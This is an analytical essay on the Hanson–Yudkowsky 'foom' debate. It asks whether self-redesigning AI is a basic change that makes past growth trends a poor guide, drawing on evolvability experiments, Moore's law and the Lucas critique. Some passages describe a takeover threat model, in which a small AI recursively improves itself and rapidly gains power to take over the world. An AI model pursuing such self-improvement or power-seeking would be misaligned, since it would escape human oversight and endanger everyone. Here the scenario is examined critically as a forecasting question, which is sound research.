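# When a change in an optimising system's basic structure makes past growth a poor guide

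## The disagreement and the terms it uses

People who forecast the long-run effects of artificial intelligence often start from how fast living things, economies and technologies have grown in the past, and how often the pace has changed. Some of them doubt that this record applies to a machine that can redesign itself. They say such a machine would change how improvements are made, so comparing it with farms, factories or species would reveal little about how fast it would improve. Others reply that history is full of novelties, that very few of them changed the overall pace of growth, and that being new is not enough reason to expect the next one to be an exception.

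The best-known version of this argument was between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), Hanson tried to summarise the dispute in a few paragraphs. ("Foom" is the debaters' slang for an AI suddenly becoming far more capable.) By Hanson's account, Yudkowsky thinks the power to change one's own mental architecture is such an enormous advantage that a cheap, weak, unnoticed AI in somebody's basement could, within about a weekend, become able to take over the world. Yudkowsky sees this as a change in the "basic" architecture of the world's best optimisation process, roughly the best available means of finding good designs. His main earlier examples are the origin of natural selection and the arrival of humans.

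Hanson answers that most large growth processes in biology and economics also fit the description of an optimisation process, so the term does not distinguish AI. Yudkowsky's case therefore depends on which changes of structure count as "basic" and how far a scenario with such a change departs from the growth already studied. These are separate judgements. Someone could agree that a self-redesigning mind is a basic change and still find the record of past growth informative about it. A plague, though far from a basic change, could ruin a forecast drawn from the years before it.

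A third question is whose categories should settle the two judgements. Hanson wants categories that a sizeable research community has already found useful on related problems, which for broad growth in capability mostly means the economics of growth. He distrusts categories made up for the occasion. Yudkowsky prefers to reason about how a particular system would work, and complained that arguments from favourite comparisons turn into "reference class tennis". Hanson concedes that AIs able to redesign minds on purpose would be a new factor and could matter. But he thinks one more factor is unlikely to have such a large effect, because by his count dozens have come and gone over the last few million years, while overall growth sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times.

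The argument started on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog the two men then shared. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, dates that round from June to December 2008. In June 2011 they debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. Between the votes taken before and after the debate, Yudkowsky's support fell from 45 to 32 and Hanson's from 40 to 33. Hanson made little of the win because, he said, contrarians usually win such debates.

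In 2013 MIRI published the posts and a transcript of the live debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The book also includes Hanson's restatement of the dispute and a long technical report by Yudkowsky, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Yudkowsky's announcement, *New report*, describes the report as a more compact and, he hoped, more coherent successor to the debate. A history of the exchange on LessWrong, a discussion forum, also includes one later post by Hanson, from 2014.

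### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth process is any process by which a system's capacity or output rises over time. Evolution, economic growth and the development of a technology can all be examples. The growth rate is the proportion by which capacity or output rises in a given period. If an economy grows by a fraction g each year, then after t years it is (1 + g)^t times its original size. The doubling time is the number of years it takes to reach twice its original size, which is ln 2 / ln(1 + g). At 5% a year, this is 0.693 / 0.0488, or about 14.2 years. An economy that doubled every month would be 2^12 = 4,096 times as large after a year.

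Hanson's historical comparisons concern lasting changes in the growth rate. A windfall that makes an economy a fifth richer but leaves it growing at 5% a year is not such a change, because the economy still doubles about every 14 years.

Yudkowsky does not offer numbers of this kind. In a November 2008 essay, reprinted in the Hanson and Yudkowsky book, he recalls his surprise when Hanson proposed checking Yudkowsky's theory against observed growth curves. It had never occurred to him that his view of optimisation ought to produce quantitative predictions. He felt he could say that progress should speed up at some point, but not that the doubling time should halve. This makes the dispute hard to judge, since Hanson forecasts doubling times and Yudkowsky mostly forecasts the direction of change.

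### Optimisation processes and self-improvement

Yudkowsky defined his terms in a June 2008 post that begins the main part of the exchange in substance, though it does not come first in page order. An optimisation process, in his sense, hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Randomly rearranging a car's parts would almost certainly not produce a vehicle of any sort, let alone one as good as the original, so a process that does produce working cars is doing optimisation.

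Yudkowsky also measures this improbability in bits. Forty bits of optimisation describes a pattern that random sampling would find about once in a trillion tries, since 2^40 is roughly 1.1 trillion. Natural selection and human intelligence both meet the definition, though selection favours whatever replicates efficiently and people want many things. In the 2013 collection, Yudkowsky admits that the description is approximate, because neither evolution nor a human being pursues fully consistent preferences. The definition is still broad enough for Hanson to apply it to economies.

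Yudkowsky divides any such process into an object level, the things it produces or improves, and a meta level, the machinery that does the improving. In biology before humans, the object level contains dinosaurs, butterflies and cats. The meta level contains natural selection and refinements such as sexual recombination, which reshuffles genes between parents. A cat is far more complicated than the process of mutation and reproduction that produced it. When people invent things, tools and theories are at the object level and the human brain is at the meta level. Writing and science are also partly at the meta level because they change how people think, though Yudkowsky considers their effect on the brain shallow. His argument that self-redesigning AI is a basic change relies on the protected level, the part of the meta level that a process cannot itself rewrite.

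Hanson quickly saw that much depends on how innovations are classified as meta-level or object-level. In a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he remarked that Yudkowsky seemed to expect meta-level innovations to raise growth rates and object-level ones not to. Economists already study which changes raise growth rates and which do not, so he wanted to see how the new distinction compared with theirs. His worry is fair, because the claim that meta-level changes speed up growth would be empty if people labelled an innovation "meta" only after growth had sped up.

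Recursive self-improvement is a system's repeated use of its own abilities to improve those same abilities. The standard example is an AI that rewrites its own source code, becomes better at programming as a result, and so does the next rewrite better. In the same collection, Yudkowsky gave a more everyday example of a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At constant speed, the wheelbarrow's position plotted against time is a straight line, but if its speed is proportional to the distance it has already covered, the plot is an exponential curve.

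An intelligence explosion is very fast growth in machine capability driven by recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky credits the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965. Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee an explosion. Yudkowsky expected that an AI too weak to understand its own design would fail to improve itself, much as a chimpanzee would fail if told to rewrite its brain.

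An intelligence explosion is also different from a general economic speed-up. Hanson extended the pattern of earlier speed-ups to forecast that the whole economy would come to double every week to every month, but he doubted that one machine would race ahead of everybody else. Yudkowsky was willing to compare the shift to recursive optimisation only with the dawn of life, and only to convey how large an event he had in mind. In 2013, Hanson gave a longer list of comparisons on Yudkowsky's behalf, which included the arrival of humans.

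### Inside and outside views

The exchange repeatedly uses two terms coined by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An inside view is a forecast built from the details and causes of the case at hand. An outside view is a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out, and the reference class is the set of cases the forecaster treats as similar. Writing in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman traces the distinction to a textbook project of his own. His team had based its forecast on the project's particular circumstances, but the book took eight more years and was never used.

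*Knowledge of Previous Tasks*, a research article on how people predict the length of tasks, describes the contrast as one between two kinds of information. Singular information concerns the task itself, such as how many parts it has, while distributional information concerns how earlier tasks went. Kahneman and Tversky propose that people have both kinds but attend to the singular kind, which leads them to underestimate how long things will take, an error known as the planning fallacy.

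The Christmas-shopping study shows the effect on a small scale. Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* recounts how Roger Buehler and colleagues asked one group of people to describe in detail where, when and how they would do their shopping. On average, this group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only for a finishing date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas, so planning in detail had made the forecasts worse.

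Strictly, this shows that one kind of inside view is harmful, not that the outside view helps, because nobody told the second group to consult earlier Christmases. A more relevant result of Buehler's, from the same essay, is that Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When the researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline. Their past experience would have given them an almost perfect forecast, but they did not use it. In a short account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Buehler adds that forecasting from a reference class has improved accuracy on large construction projects.

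Yudkowsky recommended the outside view for projects that broadly resemble earlier ones, but objected to applying it beyond such cases. In *The Outside View's Domain* (June 2008), he argued that Christmas shopping changes little from one year to the next, but that processes with different internal workings can't be assumed to behave alike. Hanson disliked having his method described as reasoning from surface resemblance. He preferred to talk about abstractions, categories that ignore some details so that different cases can be compared, and to ask which abstraction suits the purpose.

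### Common ground and stated odds

In "Setting the Stage", a post of 18 November 2008 in the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection, Hanson listed seven points on which the two seemed to agree. Machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented impact and risk. It would more likely than not appear within a century, though progress so far did not strongly suggest the next few decades. Developers might build it by hand-coding, using a few big insights and many small ones, or by emulation, which means reproducing a real human brain in software. (The list has no separate entry for training on large amounts of data, which is how developers build today's leading models.) Some people should be thinking about how to make such machines "friendly". The two also seemed to agree that many people say silly things on the subject, and that it is better to ignore them than to believe the opposite of what they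 say.

The other two points concern the use of past growth: long-term historical trends suggest something about the future, but not strongly, and mathematics and deep insights, especially from probability, can be powerful compared with trend-fitting and crude analogies. Hanson was therefore not committed to trusting a simple extrapolation from old data. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if his historical series of growth speed-ups failed to continue in the same way, Hanson put the chance of such a failure at between a quarter and a half.

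Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed modestly over whether emulation or hand-coding would succeed first, with Hanson favouring emulation. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this chance below 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to put it above 10%.

Both figures come from Hanson, and both are bounds. "Over 10%" could mean 11% or 90%. In the reply that the book prints under the post, Yudkowsky credited Good with the idea and did not comment on the number. Hanson's wording also leaves it unclear whether the odds assume that somebody builds a hand-coded AI. If they do not, some of the gap comes from his expectation that emulation would arrive sooner, which is unrelated to whether self-redesign is a basic change. Hanson attributed the gap to the abstractions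 each man relied on and to how far each trusted his own analysis. Because few other analysts had adopted Yudkowsky's abstractions, Hanson thought it was up to Yudkowsky to show how they led to a sudden, solitary and superpowerful machine.

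## What counts as a basic change in an optimising process

In June 2008, Yudkowsky argued that living things and technologies had improved enormously while the processes that improved them had hardly changed. He called self-redesign a basic change because a machine able to rewrite all of its own thinking would change the process that improves it.

### The protected-level argument

Yudkowsky starts by separating the meta level, or optimiser, from the object level that it improves. Cats belong to the object level even though their brains learn, because what a cat learns is lost when it dies. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither animal could work out how to build the other's structure. He therefore thinks that animal brains mattered little as optimisers before humans, because they were not general enough to produce many kinds of design and their results did not accumulate. Humans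 invent a very wide range of things and pass on their skills through language and writing.

Yudkowsky then claims that the optimiser has stayed almost fixed. Genes build bodies, but with few exceptions they do not improve natural selection. Progress can still speed up under a fixed optimiser because each adaptation, like each scientific discovery, opens the way to others. He compares this to a search that jumps between islands, where good islands tend to lie near better ones but the jumper's legs never change. The human brain still has the main parts it had when people invented farming. He calls the unchanging part a "protected interpreter", after software that runs other programs without being changed by them.

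One claim is that an AI able to redesign itself down to its code would still be unable to rewrite some things, at first the machine code and later the laws of physics. But neither of these searches for better designs, so the AI could revise every part of itself that does the optimising.

From this he concludes that the machine's output over time should look unlike the past. Suppose every improvement to some design takes 100 units of effort and the optimiser supplies ten units a year. Improvements then arrive once a decade, and a graph of improvements against years has the same shape as one against effort. Now let each improvement raise the yearly supply of effort by 10%. The first one still takes ten years, but the next takes 9.1 and the one after that 8.3, although each still takes 100 units of effort. Anyone extending the old graph against years would get the dates wrong. Yudkowsky made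 this complaint about Hanson's growth curves, which plot results against time. He wanted to plot results against the optimisation that went into them.

Yudkowsky made two large concessions. He granted that an AI too weak to understand its own design would gain nothing, and that he was still reasoning by analogy. A real AI doing AI research would not be Earth's history with a loop added, and such comparisons were at best good for qualitative predictions.

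Yudkowsky anticipated one objection, that each further step might need exponentially more rewriting, so the loop would gain very little. He replied that natural selection had exerted roughly constant pressure on the human lineage, and that later steps towards human intelligence do not seem to have taken exponentially longer. I don't think this is a strong reply.

Natural selection did all the redesigning of these brains, so their history shows how hard improvement was for natural selection. A mind working on its own design may find it much easier or harder. The reply also assumes that the steps were equal on some scale.

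Even if we grant every premise, the argument gives only the direction of a change, not its size. In the example above, ten improvements take 100 years with a fixed optimiser. With an optimiser that rewrites itself, they take about 68 years if each improvement adds 10% to the supply of effort. If each adds only 0.1%, they take 99.6 years, which is too small a difference from the fixed case to notice.

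The premise of a constant supply of optimisation also fits human history badly. Farming, a human invention, fed more people, and more people meant more inventors. This feedback began thousands of years before computers and required no change in the human brain.

### Inventions at the boundary

Yudkowsky named cells, DNA and sexual recombination as exceptions to the rule that genes don't change how natural selection works. With recombination, a single descendant can inherit two useful mutations that arose in different individuals. Otherwise, one line of descent has to produce both. DNA stores hereditary information separately from the molecules that do most of the cell's work. DNA and recombination both changed how natural selection operated from then on, so the protected level was always open to some change.

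Yudkowsky does not think this harms his case. He argues that biologists use a handful of simple changes, which a good programmer would think of in the first ten minutes, to divide the history of life. If so few crude changes mattered so much, a steady stream of intelligent ones should matter far more. But he also describes early natural selection as an accident that worked extremely badly. The first repairs to a very bad process may be the most valuable it ever gets. If so, their value is weak evidence about the gain from refining a process that already works well.

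Writing and science are harder to classify. Yudkowsky points out that the first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, did not become a perfect user of it, because knowing how one ought to think does not rewire the brain. This argument treats the individual brain as the optimiser. If the optimiser is a whole scientific community, then its instruments, journals and statistical methods are part of the optimiser, and scientists revise those all the time. Whether science counts as a basic change therefore depends on where one draws the optimiser's boundary, which the definition of an optimisation process does not specify.

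Suppose chemists find a drug that adds five IQ points, and people who have taken it find another that adds five more. Both drugs would be basic changes by the protected-level test, because they would alter the working of the brain itself. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so if everybody gained five points, the share of people above 145 would rise from about 0.13% to about 0.38%. Having nearly three times as many exceptional minds would greatly help research, but it would still be a single gain unless the improved chemists found the next drug sooner than the old ones would have. They might not, since cleverer doctors can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years, and there may only be two or three such drugs to find.

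An optimising compiler translates the code that programmers write into machine instructions, and looks for instructions that do the same job faster. Running it on its own source code produces a faster compiler that follows the same rules as the old one. When the faster version compiles the source again, it produces the same program in less time, so the improvement stops after one round. For the improvement to continue, the process would have to change the rules for finding faster instructions, and a programmer still writes those.

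### Engelbart's tool-building team

In the post that opens the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection, Hanson wrote that tools help to improve other tools, and that this help can run in a circle, with A improving B, B improving C and C improving A. If the circle is short and the help is strong, the tools improve together in a burst that he called a storm. Such storms usually end quickly, and he credited no more than three with a lasting effect on world economic growth. His counterexample was a group of people who had tried to build such a circle on purpose.

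Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that asks investors to pay for a private burst of rapid improvement. The company would keep its main improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what could persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson thought the real person who came closest was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart never suggested that his team would take over the world, but he had foreseen in detail what the most powerful invention of his century could do, and skilled people worked on his plan for years. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. As far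 as Hanson could tell, the team's tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. He thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments with a factor he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its resources or changes its structure. He thought that recursivity and cumulative advantage, in which earlier gains help to win later ones, explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human tool teams.

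Recursivity does make sense of Engelbart's case. A mouse speeds up editing, but people still have to think of the next invention. If Engelbart's team spent a fifth of its time on work that the new tools made twice as fast, the tools would have cut its total time by a tenth. Even infinitely fast tools would have cut it by only a fifth, because the team would still have had to do the rest of the work unaided.

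Hanson's explanation fits just as well, though, and doesn't assume a protected level. A much cleverer team might also have lacked the thousands of small insights. One project isn't enough evidence to choose between the two explanations, especially one that lost its funding. Tools that did some of the inventing themselves would be a better test, since they would remove part of the obstacle Yudkowsky had in mind but leave Hanson's in place.

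### How fixed natural selection really is

Evolvability is the capacity of living things to produce heritable, useful variation. Biologists have recognised since the 1990s that they need to explain how this capacity evolves (Pelabon, Sztepanacz and colleagues, 2025). This research bears directly on Yudkowsky's premise because evolvability belongs to the meta level.

Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) argue in *Evolutionary Connectionism* that evolution changes the three things natural selection works on: variation, differences in success and inheritance. Interactions between genes affect which bodies mutation can easily produce. Species alter their surroundings, which changes the pressures they face. New forms of reproduction change what counts as an individual. In a popular article, *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?*, Watson (2016) gives the example of an animal's limbs. If the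 front and back limbs vary independently, growing taller takes several mutations, and the intermediate stages may be worse than the starting point. But a single mutation can be an improvement if it lengthens all the limbs together.

This does not yet show that the optimiser gets better. A change in how variation arises could hinder later adaptation as easily as help it, and natural selection cannot favour a trait for its future benefits. In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) suggest that evolution can acquire knowledge without foresight, as some learning systems do. Those systems also adjust in small steps to past rewards, and they then do well on new cases because these share some structure with the old ones. Watson and Szathmáry present this as an opinion about puzzles the theory might solve.

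Kounios, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory*, simulated organisms with 100 genes and 100 traits, whose fitness depended on how well the traits went together. Such a population can get stuck on a local peak, a design that every small change makes worse even though much better designs exist. When each gene controlled exactly one trait, evolution never found the best design in 1,000 attempts. Kounios and colleagues then let the interactions between genes evolve as well. With a highly evolved network of interactions, populations reached a best design from all 1,000 random starting points. The possible mutations in the 100 genes were the same, but the network turned them into combinations of traits that were more likely to work.

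In the simulation, natural selection improved its own search. It did more than speed the search up, because the original arrangement stayed stuck. The improvement depends on good designs having something in common for the network to learn. *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) similarly distinguishes recognising the exact outline of a rattlesnake from recognising snakes in general, and only the general ability helps with a new snake.

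Evidence from living organisms came later. Wagner (2022) found little experimental evidence that evolvability is a product of adaptive evolution. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, then reported a three-year experiment designed to select for evolvability. They used two forms of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. One makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of its liquid medium, and the other makes no cellulose and colonises the mat. Each lineage had to alternate between these forms by mutation, with six days to leave the mat-forming state and three days to return to it. After each switch, the researchers started the next round from a single colony of the required form. If a lineage had produced no such colony, they counted it as extinct and replaced it with a randomly chosen surviving lineage. Lineages therefore competed on how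 readily they could mutate into the next required form.

Barnett and colleagues ran four groups of eight lineages. In two groups, lineages with faulty DNA repair took over, and mutation rates across the genome rose 300-fold and 350-fold. Another group died out at the 48th switch. In the remaining group, a sequence of seven DNA letters in one regulatory gene became prone to duplication. An extra copy disabled the gene and turned mat-forming on, and losing the copy turned it off again. The more copies there were, the more often the cell's copying machinery slipped. At its most mutable, the gene had a mutation rate about 10,000 times the original, while the rate measured across the genome did not change. As genes that mutated this way spread, the extinction rate fell from 26% to 10% per switch.

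This took a long run of earlier mutations, each of which helped the cells when it arose by producing the required form. Some made cells read the gene more often, eventually 30 times as often as the ancestor did, and this made the crucial duplication more likely. The researchers later put 32 lineages under harsher conditions, with smaller populations and a switch due every day. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a later review, describes the experiment as the first real-time demonstration that natural selection can favour features that make a lineage more adaptable.

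The experiment clearly shows natural selection altering part of its own mechanism. But the researchers designed the competition between lineages, and they accept that such strict conditions are probably uncommon in nature, although bacteria that must keep evading an immune system may face similar ones. The new ability is also narrow. The bacteria became very good at switching between two forms that their ancestors had already taken dozens of times.

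Other meta-level changes do not last. In a long-running experiment with 12 populations of *E. coli*, six evolved mutation rates about 100 times the original, and most of these rates later fell, according to *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*. Some of the machinery hardly changes. *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein* notes that the genetic code, by which cells translate genes into proteins, has been in place since life's early days. Yet a single mutation can change how fast a bacterial population adapts.

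Yudkowsky's premise therefore holds only as a claim about degree. Living things slowly and unintentionally revise small parts of the process that improves them, whereas a self-redesigning AI would deliberately revise all of it. That is still a big difference, but anyone who wants to set aside the historical record because of it needs to say how big.

Changes to an AI system can also be more or less basic. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) divides a self-improving AI into hardware, learning, code and goals, with around 30 sublevels. Turchin expects diminishing returns at each level but thinks the gains could multiply. If 30 sublevels each became 20% better and the gains multiplied, the whole system would be about 237 times better without any single change that looked basic. These figures are assumptions, not measurements, and improvements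 to different parts of a system often overlap, but the example shows that a large effect need not come from a change at the deepest level.

### Three rival criteria

At least three other tests could decide what counts as basic. In their account of major transitions in evolution, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry look for new ways of storing and passing on information and for new units of selection. A broader test counts any new feedback channel, meaning a route by which a process's products change the process itself. A third test is a lasting rise in the growth rate, regardless of structure. The table applies these tests and Yudkowsky's to the cases above.

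| Case | Rewrites the part that optimises? | Major transition? | New feedback channel? | Lasting rise in growth rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual recombination | In part | Yes | Yes | No agreed measure |
| DNA | In part | Yes | Yes | No agreed measure |
| Writing | Slightly | Arguably, as a way of storing information | Yes | Hard to separate from other causes |
| Science | Slightly | Doubtful | Yes | Hard to separate from other causes |
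| Five-point IQ drugs | Yes, by a small amount | No | Yes, if users develop the next drug | Unknown in advance |
| Compiler run on itself | No | No | Yes, for one round | No |
| Engelbart's tools | No | No | Yes | No |
| Self-redesigning AI | Yes | Not for that reason alone | Yes | Unknown in advance |

Biologists defined major transitions for their own purposes, which partly meets Hanson's demand for categories that a research community already finds useful. A new unit of selection appears when things that once reproduced independently can reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Watson and colleagues trace the series from self-replicating molecules through chromosomes, cells and many-celled organisms to highly social groups such as ant colonies.

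But this test picks out the wrong feature when applied to AI. An AI whose skills could be copied whole into another machine might count as a new way of passing on information even if it could not alter its own code, while a machine that rewrote itself completely but never reproduced might not count at all. The test also does not give the size of the effect. Watson and colleagues leave open whether a new unit of selection will help or hinder later adaptation, and whether the transitions have a common cause or are separate accidents.

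The feedback test comes closer to what Yudkowsky cares about, and people can apply it before they know the outcome. Its weakness is that every case in the table passes. A computer mouse that helps people design the next mouse counts as a feedback channel, and so does the bacterial repeat.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, show in a mathematical model why the size of the effect remains open. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, and p is the probability of the first. A fraction f of a lineage behaves in the way that suits the first state and the rest behave in the way that suits the other. Those who turn out to be wrong leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p. Any other value costs it

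p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

in expected logarithmic growth per generation, a loss that Lo and Zhao call growth regret. With p at 0.8 and f at 0.5 the loss is 0.193, so the lineage typically falls about 18% further behind the best-adapted one in each generation.

Lo and Zhao then ask how quickly this loss shrinks after the environment changes. Under natural selection alone, each lineage keeps the behaviour it inherited, and adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the right behaviour starts out rare. With inherited learning, adaptation time no longer depends on how rare that behaviour was. Adaptation is faster still if individuals can also generate variants of themselves and keep the best, provided that learning works well enough. In the most favourable case, the gain from n variants grows roughly as 2 log n, so each tenfold increase in the number of variants adds about the same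 amount. On harder problems, the gain levels off. Knowing that a feedback channel is new is not enough to tell which of these cases applies.

It is also unclear from the model what it would mean for a system to have no protected level. The model's most advanced agents choose how many variants to try, but not how to judge them. When Lo and Zhao give them a wrong target, more search brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as their measured performance improves. A system that cannot revise its standard of judgement still has a protected level that shapes its work. If it could revise the standard, it would need some other way to tell whether the revision was good.

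Judging improvements can also take a lot of work. Turchin reports, for example, that it takes more than 10,000 games to confirm that a chess program is about 1% better than its predecessor. A score of 5,050 to 4,950 would not be convincing, because if the programs were equally good and no games were drawn, the new one would lead by at least that much about one time in six by chance.

The growth-rate test takes the size of a change into account. It is close to the way Hanson counts his storms, and an invention does not pass it just by looking clever. But nobody can apply the test until growth has risen and stayed high for some time, so we cannot use it to decide in advance whether self-redesigning AI belongs with the storms that mattered. And when several novelties arrive close together, a later rise in growth does not show which of them caused it.

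Yudkowsky tried to judge an innovation's size in advance when he commented on the UberTool post. He wrote that such a company would have to be doing something on the order of inventing animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and he thought farming set too low a standard. He asked why an innovation that honestly looked much larger than farming should not have at least as large an effect. This test depends on how large an innovation looks to the person assessing it, and Engelbart's tools looked very large in 1968.

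## When a change in causes makes past cases unreliable

A trend is useful for forecasting as long as its causes keep working in roughly the same way. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, based his reply to Hanson's growth curves on this point. He wanted to explain when a forecaster should trust similar past cases and when to set them aside.

### Three kinds of forecasting problem

On some problems, people can predict each piece precisely, even for something that has never existed before. Engineers could plot the path of the first moon rocket before its launch, and they can verify a new computer chip before it is manufactured. Yudkowsky calls this kind of prediction the strong inside view.

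Other problems, such as software projects, come from what he calls a barrel of causally similar ones. For these, as for Christmas shopping, he prefers the outside view and thinks forecasters should not adjust it for the reasons they expect this time to go better.

That leaves new things whose underlying causes differ from those of earlier cases, and whose results nobody knows enough to calculate. For these, Yudkowsky recommends a weak inside view, in which the forecaster pictures the causal process and draws only loose conclusions, and only where nearly all the considerations favour one side.

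It is hard to tell which sort of problem one has, and anyone who dislikes a discouraging record can claim that the causes have changed. Hanson complained about this in a June 2008 post that Yudkowsky later quoted. He wrote that people who hear that outside views work better usually explain why their own case is exceptional, and he reminded readers of the old rules that supposedly did not apply to the dotcom economy.

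Yudkowsky treats it as a warning sign when somebody extends a regularity in a process's output across a change in the process itself, without describing that process. Suppose a shop's takings have risen by 3% a year for a decade because a nearby factory kept hiring. If the factory closes, the shop's past accounts are a poor guide to the next year's takings. A forecast based on the number of people with jobs nearby would have a better chance of being right.

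The same trend can therefore be a good guide over one period and a bad one over another. In 2008 Yudkowsky would not have bet against Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, continuing to 2015. But he objected to extending it past the arrival of machines much cleverer than the engineers who had kept it going. He also noted that house prices rose for a long time and then fell without any great change in how real estate works, so a broken trend is not in itself evidence of a basic change.

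Yudkowsky wondered which method had done better in past cases where a fitted trend and a weak inside view disagreed, but he could not think of one. Experiments support the outside view, at least for essays and shopping, but in 2008 he could offer no similar evidence for the weak inside view. The weak inside view's forecasts are also easier to get right because they give only a direction.

### Moore's law after human engineers

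*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recounts a 2001 exchange between Yudkowsky and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist known for extrapolating trends in computing. Kurzweil had a graph on which a $1,000 computer became as powerful as one human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion, all on the same trend. Yudkowsky objected, asking whether it made sense to continue a trend set by human engineers once there were minds with a billion times as much computing power. Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence was exactly what would keep Moore's law going.

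Yudkowsky thought this had cause and effect the wrong way round. In his view, better chips are harder to design and make, engineers overcome the difficulty with knowledge and tools, and Moore's law describes how quickly they do it. The 18 months between doublings depend on how fast the engineers work, not on calendar time, so faster engineers should produce a faster trend.

Kurzweil suggested on the spot that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at improving them, which would preserve the dates. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. If the difficulty had always risen that steeply, human engineers should not have managed exponential progress. If it had not, it would have to jump just as machines took over the research. (Yudkowsky adds that it would be unfair to hold Kurzweil to an off-the-cuff answer.)

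He then takes an extreme case. Nerve signals travel at 100 metres a second at most, less than a millionth of the speed of light, and he infers that thinking could physically run at least a million times faster than it does in a brain. Minds at that speed would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and as much thinking as fits between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing in 20.9 hours. He asks whether they would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

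Faster thinking would probably speed up chip development, but, as with Engelbart's tools, the work that does not speed up sets a limit. If a generation of chips takes 12 months of thinking and six months of manufacturing and testing, thinking a million times faster makes progress only three times as fast. Yudkowsky accepts that fast minds would also need fast tools and sensors, and he expects a capable agent to work around any obstacle it meets. If so, the speed of progress depends on how quickly the agent can get around the slowest obstacle, and its thinking speed alone does not determine that. He does not believe the simple equation in which computers that design computers become infinitely fast within three years.

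One argument for trusting the trend, which Yudkowsky constructs but Kurzweil did not make, is that Moore's law had already survived several changes in the type of hardware, whereas nobody had any experience of superintelligence. Those were changes in causes too, but human engineers did the work throughout, so the record does not include the change that Yudkowsky cares about. A similar trend, in how fast a processor carries out instructions one after another, broke down in 2004 with the same sort of engineers in charge, so the people doing the research are evidently not the only cause that matters.

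Yudkowsky adds in a footnote that Intel, the chip maker, may have adjusted its research spending to keep up with what the industry expected from Moore's law. In that case, the smooth curve partly reflects a target that managers were trying to hit, and it could hide large swings in how hard the engineering was.

### The Lucas critique

Economists had argued over a similar problem since the 1970s. In his 1976 essay *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, the American economist Robert Lucas criticised the practice of using relations fitted to past data to predict what a new policy would do. His best-known example was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists had concluded from it that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

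Lucas built a small model to show how this could fail. Sellers in many separate markets see the price of their own product but not the general level of prices. When a seller's price goes up, demand for that product may have risen, which is a reason to produce more. Or all prices may have risen, which is not. The seller can only guess, using past experience. If prices in general rise more than people expected, sellers everywhere partly mistake this for higher demand for their own goods, and total output goes up. In simplified form, with output and prices in logarithms, the model gives

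output − normal output = θβ × (inflation − expected inflation).

Here β measures how strongly sellers respond to what looks like a better price for their own product. The other term, θ, is τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² measures how much individual prices vary around the general price level and σ² measures how much the general level varies around what people expected.

Suppose θβ is 0.5, inflation averages 2%, and people expect 2%. Output is then about 1% above normal in a year with 4% inflation and about 1% below normal in a year with none. An economist who plots many such years gets a steady line, which implies that holding inflation at 6% would keep output 2% above normal. Output does rise that much at first, but once people expect 6%, the gain is 0.5 × (6 − 6), or zero. The economist could not have learned this from the old data, because average inflation had never changed while economists were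 collecting them.

The slope of the line can change as well. If β is 1 and σ² equals τ², θ is one half. If a new policy makes the general price level more erratic and triples σ², θ falls to a quarter. Sellers now assume that most price rises are general ones, and surprise inflation has half its former effect on output.

Lucas condensed the essay into one syllogism. Economic models describe the best decisions people can make in their circumstances, and those decisions change when the circumstances do. A change of policy will therefore alter the relations in the model.

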